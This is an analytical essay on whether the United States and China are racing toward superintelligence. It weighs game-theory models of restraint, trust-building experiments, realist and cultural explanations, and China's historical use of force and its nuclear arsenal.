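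They also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those returns matter more than the prize for being first. Cooperation can then last if each country threatens to race permanently once the other cheats, provided that both earn more in the meantime when they hold back than when they race. If the prize is large, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer.

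A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic result. It starts with a game in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time. Repeated rounds can help in one RAND model but hurt in the other, so these results depend heavily on how the modeller sets up the game.

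### Restraint that comes from weakness

The previous section's evidence that China is not racing to AGI might only show that it can't. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that a shortage of chips holds them back. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese labs call this shortage a main obstacle. If they are right, China's apparent restraint could end as soon as it gets enough chips.

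Anthropic competes with these labs and gains from controls that keep chips away from them, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A state content with its position and an ambitious but weak one would both train smaller models, so we can learn little about China's ambitions from the size of its models. Better evidence would come from things China could do but chooses not to. If it got plenty of advanced chips, putting most of them into factories and phones would count against the argument that weakness explains its smaller models, while putting them into one giant training run would support it.

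The shortage also wouldn't explain any caution by China in building autonomous drones or automating parts of its nuclear command, because neither requires the world's best chips.

### The claim that Beijing's aims are hostile

Some people expect China to race because of its intentions rather than the structure of the international system. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, think the evidence of hostile intent is plain. Their *What Does America Want from China?*, written during the Biden administration, quotes a secret speech in which Xi said that "capitalism will inevitably perish and socialism will inevitably triumph". In another statement, Xi called the struggle with Western countries irreconcilable. Pottinger and Gallagher also point to China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine and its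 purchases of Iranian oil.

Xi's secret speech is better evidence than a public denial of ambition, because he had less reason to reassure his listeners. But a Communist leader content with China's place in the world might still repeat party doctrine about the fall of capitalism. China's help for Russia is harder to dismiss because it was an act that carried some risk, though a state that felt surrounded might also want to keep a powerful friend.

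Pottinger and Gallagher's argument and the realist one both imply that we shouldn't count on Chinese restraint, but they can't both be the main explanation for China's behaviour. Pottinger and Gallagher blame China's form of government. They write of Marxist-Leninist dictatorships that "the more comfortable they are, the more aggressive they become", and conclude that a weaker China would be easier to manage. A structural realist would expect even a democratic China to compete. And if fear is what drives Beijing, weakening China could make it more dangerous, so anyone who uses both arguments has to say which one should guide policy when they conflict.

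### The same inference from Beijing

Chinese writers reason about Washington in much the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic called on leading labs to slow or pause development of their most advanced models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed a few days earlier to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The Chinese experts mentioned earlier, who distrusted Amodei's call to slow down, also looked for a self-interested motive behind it.

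Chinese leaders apply this reasoning to American policy as well. According to Perry World House, they see American chip controls as proof that depending on foreign technology is dangerous. They respond by building their own industry, which they consider defensive but many in Washington see as a bid for dominance. This mutual suspicion gives the structural position some support, because it suggests the suspicion does not come only from American culture.

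### Where structure falls short

Structure alone does not explain why states in similar positions have chosen differently. Sweden was neutral, near the Soviet Union and able to build nuclear weapons, but it abandoned its programme by the early 1970s. France built nuclear weapons even though it had the protection of an American alliance. Realists can answer that Sweden expected Western help in a war, and that France doubted America would risk its own cities to save Paris. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on what each government believed, and structural realism was attractive because it could be applied without looking inside states. Slenzok objects more generally that structural realists treat each state as a single actor.

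American policy is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to let its rival buy the main input to AI. If, as a realist could reply, Washington does not yet understand the stakes, then the distribution of power is not enough to predict a race. We also need to know what leaders believe and which companies they listen to.

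A more practical worry is that acting on the assumption can make it true, as can spreading the story of a race. Bauschard argues that a large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner himself expected strong temptations to strike first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before 2029, and Ege Erdil, who puts the chance at about 20%, debated the next steps in November 2026. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

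Realists can reply that the spiral is exactly what they predict, since it is the tragedy in Mearsheimer's title. They can add that suspicion is less dangerous than misplaced trust, and point to the Soviet Union, which ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. They can also argue that America has already tried reassurance. Pottinger and Gallagher quote Rush Doshi's observation that China's leaders kept seeing an existential threat even while American policy was "largely benign and welcoming".

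Doshi's observation is the most troubling for anyone who hopes a gentler American policy would calm Beijing. It is less damaging to the case for an agreement both sides can check, because such an agreement does not require either side to stop being afraid. The claim that suspicion is safer holds for a weapon that mainly threatens the enemy, but it is much weaker for a superintelligence that its makers might not be able to control. In the RAND model, this danger makes c large, and a purely selfish state would then hold back if it were confident that its rival was doing the same.

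## The case that rivals share the fear and can still agree on limits

Supporters of agreements between rivals can grant that the Chinese and American governments are both selfish and suspicious, and argue that this similarity makes agreement easier. If the same disaster would ruin both, each has its own reason to avoid it and can guess the other's reason from its own. An American who assumes that Xi Jinping would hate to lose control of a superintelligence is projecting, but the assumption is probably right, because hardly any ruler would want that.

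Shared fear helps rivals agree on limits only for disasters that would hurt both sides, such as a nuclear launch caused by a false alarm or the loss of control over a superintelligence. It does less to restrain autonomous drones, because each side's drones mostly threaten the other.

### How much trust restraint requires

The two-in-three threshold given earlier for the assurance game comes from comparing a state's expected payoffs from holding back and from racing. Suppose state A thinks B will hold back with probability q. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4q. If A races, it gets 3 with probability q and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2 + q. Holding back is better when 4q > 2 + q, or when q is above two thirds.

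Suppose that two racing states would cut so many corners that they might lose control of what they build, which lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. A then expects 1 + 2q from racing, and the threshold drops to one half. A trusts B no more than before, but it needs less trust because racing now protects it less well.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 2 + 3q from racing and only 4q from holding back, so it does better by racing however much it trusts B. Making mutual racing more dangerous doesn't change this, because A would still expect 1 + 4q from racing. Racing alone has to be dangerous too. If a lone racer could also lose control, and that risk lowered both states' payoffs by 2 whenever either raced, A's payoff from racing alone would fall to 3, below the 4 it gets when both hold back, and A would be in an assurance game.

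| Game (mutual restraint is always worth 4) | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 0 | Over 67% |
| Assurance game, mutual racing more dangerous | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing more dangerous | 5 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma, any racing dangerous to both | 3 | 0 | −2 | Over 67% |

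### Threats that frighten and concessions that tempt

A state could try to earn trust by making a concession, but scholars have long disagreed about what concessions do. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) as one between two models of how wars start. In both, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the other side to give way. In the spiral model, the government makes threats, and its frightened rival arms instead of backing down. In the deterrence model, it makes concessions to an aggressor, who sees weakness and demands more. Reading notes on adambrown.info link the spiral model to the First World War, when states exaggerated each other's hostility. They link the deterrence model to the Second, when aggressors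 underestimated how willing the status quo powers were to fight.

The models imply opposite policies. An American rush towards superintelligence could provoke the Chinese race it was meant to pre-empt if Beijing is acting out of fear, while an American pause could give Beijing the lead if it is acting out of ambition. New Chinese data centres alone would not show which motive Beijing has. American planners in the Cold War often did not try to find out what motivated the Soviet Union. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, writes that they estimated Soviet intentions by combining what the Soviet Union could do with worst-case scenarios. That method gives the same answer whether a rival is fearful or ambitious.

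A rival's reaction to a change in pressure is better evidence. A frightened state should relax at least a little after a concession that makes it safer, while an ambitious one should exploit it. Jervis, quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide on military strategy, advised people who debate policy to ask what the adversary could do that would bear on their views. Someone who believes in the spiral might agree to reconsider if Beijing answered a confirmed American slowdown with a secret training run of record size, and someone who believes in deterrence might do so if Beijing answered by opening its own data centres to inspection.

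Even this test can mislead, because a frightened rival may take the concession for a trick, as some Chinese experts took Amodei's call to slow down. Better understanding also would not end every conflict. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and call those that come from competition for security "tragic spirals". Two governments in a tragic spiral may judge each other's present aims correctly and still arm, since those aims could change. They would need limits they could check, not just a better opinion of each other.

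### Earning trust in small steps

Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, asked how a peaceful state could prove its intentions without risking ruin. His answer was reassurance, an action that convinces a rival because an aggressive state would lose too much by taking it. His *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models each state as either benign, with the preferences of the assurance game, or hostile, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. The two states play twice, and their moves in the first round can reveal their types before the second.

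The payoffs in an experiment from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrate the mechanism. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperates, 33 cents if neither cooperates, and nothing if its partner exploits it. A hostile player earns $1 for exploiting its partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first round multiplies all these amounts by a number that sets its stakes.

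Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign. A hostile player who poses as benign in the first round gives up 33 cents times that round's stakes, whatever its partner does. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign partner in the second round and gaining 67 cents times that round's stakes, an average gain of about 22 cents times the stakes. Posing is therefore worthwhile only when the first-round stakes are below two thirds of the second-round stakes.

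A benign player loses less by cooperating first, because it likes mutual cooperation. Its average loss is about 11 cents times the first-round stakes, and it stands to gain 22 cents in the second round. It should cooperate as long as the first-round stakes are less than double those of the second. When the first-round stakes are between two thirds and double those of the second, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so cooperation proves that a player is benign.

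Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start, but with less trust the first step must be smaller and the range is narrower. With the same payoffs and only a one-in-ten chance of a benign partner, the first-round stakes would have to be between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. A government that cannot measure its own stakes in AI, let alone its rival's, would have trouble finding a concession of that size.

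### A laboratory test of reassurance

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, to play this game for money at Purdue University. Each player knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

Moderate stakes worked best, as Kydd had predicted. When little was at stake in the first round, hostile players often cooperated too, so benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but few players dared to cooperate.

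Benign pairs nevertheless cooperated much less than the theory predicted, which was that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, the rate peaked at just over 40%, and even with high trust it reached only 54%. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

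This caution cost the players money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round brought an expected 91 cents, against 65 cents for defecting. Benign players who defected when cooperation would have paid were also worse judges of their partners, guessing the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to the lack of a world government. So Mearsheimer's theory could describe how some leaders behave even if its reasoning is wrong.

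Students playing for a dollar provide weak evidence of how a president or a Politburo would act. Leaders may reason more carefully, or they may be more fearful because a single mistake could be disastrous. States can also talk, inspect each other and sign agreements, which the players could not do, so an agreement with checks might bring more cooperation than the experiment did. The effect of starting trust is still a bad sign for governments that distrust each other as much as Washington and Beijing do. Surveys can help show how far that distrust is justified.

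### Why a race could threaten whoever runs it

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts for the sake of argument two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It then argues that a state which believed these things and wanted to survive should prefer that nobody race.

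Racing to build superintelligence could lead to war. If an American system could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this risk. China might not understand what was coming, but then America would have no Chinese project to beat. America might keep its project secret, but the buildings, electricity and researchers it needed would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage adds to the danger, because China could keep up by stealing the research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. Jervis saw a similar danger in the Cold War, when leaders deep in a conflict might decide that war was inevitable and that striking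 first was the only way to limit the destruction.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismissed it would also underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

The danger that most strongly supports this case is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers' survival if they could not control it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a state could gain a decisive lead only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise others would catch up, and that fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control each new system. Anyone who argues that AI could bring a greater advantage must therefore also accept that pursuing it would be more dangerous.

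Katzke and Futerman also share the worry that an American superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. This is a weaker reason for restraint because the president or party leader making the decision might expect to control the system and see the extra power as a benefit. They model each state as a single actor. Roussel and colleagues admit the same limitation in their own model, noting that politicians also compete at home and that elections reward short-term choices.

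Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. In their illustrative example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

But another example in the same paper requires far more trust. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would build, and would change its mind only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

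The two answers, 11% and 90%, differ because falling behind is only slightly worse than mutual racing in the first example but as bad as human extinction in the second. The more a government fears defeat, the better the checks must be, and the people who most want America to race usually fear defeat the most.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals start by sharing methods for keeping AI under control, which is easier than agreeing on limits. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share these methods even without a treaty. They compare this with the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also think sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. By Kydd's reasoning, the signal would be weak, because an ambitious state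 would also want its rival's systems under control and would share the same methods. Delaying a major training run would be more convincing, since an ambitious state would be giving up something it wanted.

They are also cautious about how long any limit could last. Better algorithms may eventually let many groups build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then a deal between two governments would not be enough.

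### When the prisoner's dilemma returns

The most serious objection is that a state might still prefer to build superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* says that if the danger of war, lost control or political upheaval is more than negligible, both governments would prefer that neither build it. This shows that they would rather both stop than both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show that either would give up the chance to build alone. A government that expected to win and stay in control might still take that chance. The paper partly rules this out by assuming that states want security rather than dominance, but offensive realists reject that assumption.

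How much danger would be enough? *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a simple way to work it out. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from losing control and p the chance of losing control, with a value of 0 if nobody builds. A state that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, so it prefers that nobody build when

p > W / (W + D).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

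The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so fear of defeat can't create a prisoner's dilemma by itself, though it can make restraint require more trust than any realistic inspection could provide. The dilemma comes from a prize so attractive that a state would pursue it even if its rival had stopped.

The size of the prize also matters in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If two evenly matched states are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner takes everything, the formulas imply that each will answer a pause with a pause only if it considers an uncontrolled superintelligence at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, it pauses whatever its rival does. If the loser of a race that ends safely still gets 30% of what the winner gets, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the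 benefits could therefore lead states to pause even if they feared superintelligence somewhat less.

With the same 15% risk of catastrophe, the harm would have to be 5.7 times as large as the prize under the forum post's formula, compared with 1.6 times in this model. The results differ mainly because nobody gets superintelligence after a mutual pause in the post, while in this model someone still wins it safely. These numbers show the direction of each factor's effect, but a government cannot use them to work out which game it is in.

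Leaders also act on their own estimates of the risk. A president who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand may face the dilemma again, whatever the engineers say. Others may believe the danger is real and accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

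Both governments need to believe in the danger, and each needs to know that the other does. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour speed until the two sides have ways to establish this common knowledge. Without it, two governments that both fear superintelligence could still fall into a perceptual dilemma and race. Roussel and colleagues see concern spreading and cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. Rendall and colleagues also find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

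The last difficulty, raised by Aschenbrenner, is that a state that cheats might win outright. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments quoted in the forum post, adds that building a superintelligence and using it might be a single act, so a state that had kept its promise could not retaliate. Ash also claims that agreement makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. By the formula above, that is true only if winning is at least as good as catastrophe is bad. The point about retaliation still holds, so an agreement on superintelligence would need a way to detect cheating while the project was still under way.

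## How often rivals have used force, and whether culture explains it

If some states are more willing to use violence than others, they should have used force more often. China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 (RAND, 2025), though border fighting with Vietnam continued through the 1980s. Since 1979, the United States has fought Iraq twice, bombed Serbia and spent twenty years at war in Afghanistan, while Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine. On this evidence, China looks by far the most peaceful of the three.

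China's record looks different if the count starts in 1949. In its first thirty years the People's Republic fought American-led forces in Korea, went to war with India and Vietnam, and ambushed Soviet troops on a river island that both countries claimed. The Chinese government puts its own dead in Korea at about 197,000. A cultural explanation of China's behaviour has to account for both the violent decades and the quieter ones.

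### How the choice of count changes the ranking

Wars are rare, so scholars also count smaller events. A "militarised interstate dispute" is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. An intervention is usually a deployment of forces abroad, but researchers disagree about how large a deployment must be to count.

In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, Kushi and Toft (2023) found almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half of them happened after 1950, and more than a quarter after the Cold War, when the United States had no rival of its own size. Kushi and Toft think that threats to American security cannot explain the later ones. An offensive realist could reply that a state without a rival intervenes more because nobody can stop it.

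The Military Intervention Project's broad definition of intervention includes threats, displays of force and covert operations, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022), and humanitarian assistance, according to Data Is Plural (2023). *MIP Research* reports that the standard dataset of militarised disputes has only about half as many American cases as the project's, and a Congressional Research Service list has about 65% as many.

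*Anticipating Adversary Military Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2021) counts 165 interventions by 13 American adversaries between 1946 and 2018. Kushi and Toft count more than 200 American interventions since the Second World War, but this doesn't show that America intervened more often than those adversaries combined, because the two counts use different criteria. Kavanagh and her colleagues included ground deployments only if they reached 100 person-years, such as 1,200 troops for a month, and left out isolated deployments of a few ships or aircraft. A brief American show of force at sea could therefore appear in Kushi and Toft's count while a similar Chinese one was missing from the other. Both counts also end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

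In *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston avoided this problem by using one dataset for every major power. He found that China was involved in more disputes per year than any major power except the United States. He warned against calling China the second most aggressive power, because the count includes disputes that other states started.

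He also scored each dispute from 1, for no military response, to 5, for war. China's average was higher than the norm and America's was lower, and both differences were too large to put down to chance. A finer score, on which a threat to blockade counts as 4 and an all-out war can reach 105, gave the same result. So once China was in a dispute, it tended to respond more aggressively than the norm.

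An average like this can make a state that makes many threats look less aggressive than it is. Suppose one state fights a single war and does nothing else, so its average is 5. Another fights the same war and also makes nine displays of naval force, each scoring 3. Its average is 3.2, although it has fought just as much and threatened more. America's low average may partly reflect how often it sends ships as a show of force.

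China's rate then fell to 0.3 disputes a year in the early 1990s, the lowest of any major power, compared with 2.6 for the United States. Johnston put little weight on so few cases, but there is reason to expect a fall. Unresolved territorial disputes account for 84% of China's uses of force, according to a talk announcement from the University of Pennsylvania. Vasquez and Henehan (2001) found in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* that such disputes make war more likely for states in general. China began with many neighbours and unsettled borders but has since settled most of those on land, so it may have become more peaceful largely because it had less to fight about.

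### When China has fought over territory

China's territorial disputes are a better test than a list of its wars, because they include cases where it could have fought but did not. Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, examined 23 disputes and found that China used force 16 times, across six of them. It made concessions in 17, including some where it also fought. The land it seized was less than 3% of all the territory it had contested since 1949.

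Fravel explains the fighting by changes in bargaining power, which in his account depends on how much of the disputed land a state already holds and how much military force it can use across the whole area. A state that sees its position weakening expects a worse settlement later, so it has a reason to fight now. On land, China fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, whose armies could challenge its control of the border, but not weaker neighbours. At sea, it fought over islands where it held little or nothing.

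Taiwan is an example. In 1954 the United States and the Nationalist government on the island were discussing a defence treaty, which Chinese leaders feared would make Taiwan's separation from the mainland permanent. Mao told the Politburo in July that China had to find a way to "destroy the possibility" of a treaty. In September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland. The United States and the Nationalists signed the treaty in December anyway.

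Six in 23 is a poor measure of China's overall readiness to fight, because it leaves out two of China's biggest wars. The Korean War was not a territorial dispute, and Fravel excluded the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because he judged that China mainly wanted to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion. He also gives no comparable figure for the United States or Russia.

Even China's concessions may have had a competitive purpose. Li (2015), in *Applying offensive realism to the rise of China*, argues that Beijing rewarded neighbours that kept their distance from its great-power rivals and punished those that did not, using restraint and coercion together to keep American influence away from its borders. This is plausible, but almost any mix of concessions and attacks would fit it, so the border record is only weak evidence for it.

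### Whether a stronger China fights more

If China fights when its position is weakening, it should fight less as it grows stronger, but statistical studies disagree about whether it has. Jung and Lee, in *The Offensive Realists Are Not Wrong*, studied 1976 to 2001 and found that growing power encouraged China to start military conflicts. Xiang, Primiano and Huang (2015), in *Aggressive or Peaceful Rise?*, studied 1979 to 2010 and found no sign of more conflict as China's economy and military budget grew.

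Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Jung and Lee looked at conflicts that China initiated against Asian states and major powers, while Xiang and his co-authors looked at disputes between China and other states generally. A rising China could start more fights while its neighbours became warier of starting them, which would leave the total unchanged. Including distant countries that China had no quarrel with could also hide a change in its own region. The later study also covers nine more years in which China grew quickly without going to war.

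Ros and Sciorati (2024), in *China's conflict behaviour*, find that China's disputes from 1949 to 2014 depended strongly on territorial claims and on the gap in power between China and its target. They also find that infighting in the ruling party and a vulnerable regime can make China less inclined to use force, which counts against the common fear that a troubled government will start a war to distract its people. *The Taming of The Red Dragon* attributes China's use of force between 1949 and 2001 mainly to what its leaders believed. Under Mao they saw the world as a fight among enemies, and after he died they came to see it as one where rivals could live by some rules. This supports the idea that outlook matters, but that outlook changed within a generation.

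None of these studies covers Xi Jinping's years in power in much depth, and China has become more coercive in that time. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 men died. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island, and some flew over it. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

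China did this while its military position was improving, which fits Jung and Lee's result better than Fravel's. Taiwan may be an exception, because Beijing could believe the island is drifting away politically even as the military balance moves in China's favour. The soldiers at Galwan fought with clubs partly because China and India had agreed in 1996 not to open fire near the border, and China often sends coastguard ships where it could send warships. These methods may show that China is reluctant to go to war, or only that it expects to win without one.

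Russia has been more willing to fight. In *Russia's Military Interventions*, Charap, Geist and colleagues (2021) counted 25 interventions since 1991, more than any other competitor of the United States had made since the Cold War. Syria was the only one outside the former Soviet region that involved combat. They found that Russia tended to act when it thought it was about to lose influence in its neighbourhood, and noted that it had warned for years about Ukraine. Five months after they published, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The motive fits their pattern, though the invasion was far larger than anything Russia had attempted since 1991.

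China has often given warnings too. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* describes how Beijing first tried to deter opponents with threats before it used force. Two states with very different traditions therefore seem to fight for a similar reason, the fear of losing ground, and both tend to warn their opponents first. Since 1991 Russia has lost much ground while China has mostly gained it, and that could explain much of the difference in how often they fight, without reference to culture. China's recent record may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act if it thought it was losing.

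### Was there a Confucian peace?

Others infer China's attitude to force from older history. David Kang, who co-wrote the study of China's stated goals, argues for a peaceful tradition in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). Between the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 and the Opium War with Britain around 1840, he counts only two wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam. China invaded Vietnam in the early fifteenth century, and Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s. European states fought each other far more often in those centuries. Kang attributes this relative peace to a shared Confucian culture in which neighbours acknowledged China's higher rank and sent tribute, and China mostly left them to govern themselves.

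This peace did not extend to the nomads on China's northern and western frontiers, whom China fought repeatedly. Kang acknowledges these wars and argues that the nomads did not share the Confucian culture and so stood outside the order it supported. But the United States also stands outside that order. If shared culture kept the peace, its position today is more like the Mongols' than the Koreans'. Korea may also have accepted its lower rank because it could not have won a war with China.

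Johnston studied the Mongol frontier in *Cultural Realism* (1995). He read the military classics that Chinese officials studied and the advice they gave Ming emperors. The texts contained two sets of ideas. In one, which sounded Confucian, a good ruler won people over by virtue and used force as a last resort. In the other, conflict was normal, enemies would not change, and a ruler should attack when he was strong enough. Johnston found that the second set matched what the Ming did, which was to attack more when they were strong and turn to defence or accommodation when they were weak. The Confucian language mostly justified decisions that officials had reached on other grounds.

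Yuan-kang Wang reached a similar conclusion about the Song and Ming dynasties in *Harmony and War* (2011). In the early fifteenth century, for example, the Yongle emperor led five campaigns into Mongolia. After the Mongols captured one of his successors in 1449, the Ming relied increasingly on walls. If Confucian culture had restrained the Ming, they should have held back when they were strong too. Wang expects the pattern to return, with China "gradually shift[ing] to an offensive grand strategy" once it has enough power (quoted in CIMSEC's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*).

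The two critics disagree about the cause. Wang thinks any state in China's position would have behaved the same way. Johnston thinks Chinese officials learned their hard view of the world from texts and each other, which makes it a strategic culture, though a far from peaceful one. His explanation leaves more room for change, because leaders can stop believing what they have learned.

Confucian teaching also permits war. Mearsheimer, in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, cites the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong, who writes that Confucius and Mencius opposed only unjust wars. That limit restrains governments little, because they rarely judge their own wars unjust. According to Johnston, Chinese writers who say their country has seldom invaded others leave out the periods when the Mongol Yuan and Manchu Qing dynasties ruled it. That exclusion is hard to justify, because Beijing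 has long traced its claim to Tibet back to the Yuan, and China's western borders come largely from Qing conquests.

### China's nuclear weapons as a test

When China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, it promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For about fifty years afterwards, it kept its arsenal in the low hundreds of warheads at most, and it seems to have stored most of them apart from its missiles. The American arsenal peaked at more than 30,000 warheads in the 1960s, and the Soviet arsenal at about 40,000 in the 1980s.

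China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, put the 2020 figure at about 320, so the growth may be less sudden than the Pentagon's estimates imply. But nobody seriously disputes that China is greatly expanding its arsenal, and in 2021 independent researchers used satellite photographs to identify about 300 new missile silos under construction in the north of the country.

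Someone who believed in a lasting Chinese tradition of restraint would have predicted the small arsenal but not its expansion, which an offensive realist would have expected sooner. Poverty cannot be the whole reason the arsenal stayed small, because China's economy grew rapidly for three decades before the arsenal did. Mao and his successors seem to have thought that a few weapons were enough to stop other states from blackmailing China, and to have kept this view even when they could have afforded many more.

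The security dilemma explains the timing of China's nuclear build-up better than culture does. In a footnote to his 1998 study, Johnston warned that American missile defences might undermine China's "fragile deterrent" and lead it to modernise its nuclear forces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, that a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them, and that American defences could stop ten. Ten missiles would survive the attack, and the defences would stop them all. With 400 missiles, 40 would survive and 30 would get through. A government that only wanted to be able to strike back would therefore have good reason to quadruple its force.

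A more ambitious government would build the same silos. If China could be sure of striking back, the United States might hesitate to defend Taiwan, and China could fight a conventional war there at less risk. This is plausible, since Russia has used nuclear threats since 2022 to discourage Western countries from doing more for Ukraine. The defensive explanation will look more likely if China's arsenal levels off once enough missiles could survive an attack, and less likely if it keeps growing towards American numbers.

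China's record gives mixed evidence on whether rivals will agree to limits. In July 2024 it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. That month it also suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it has long refused to discuss weapon numbers until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. By Kydd's reasoning about reassurance, the promise was never very convincing, because a state planning a first strike could make it too. Storing warheads apart from missiles was more reassuring, because it made a surprise attack harder to launch. According to the Pentagon, China is now keeping more of its force ready to fire, which weakens that reassurance even though the promise stands.

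### How different the rivals are

If China differed in kind from the United States and Russia, it would refuse to use force where they would use it. There is no clear case of it refusing over anything its leaders considered vital. China fought the United States, the strongest country in the world, in Korea when China was poor and had no nuclear weapons. In 1969 it attacked Soviet troops and risked a nuclear war.

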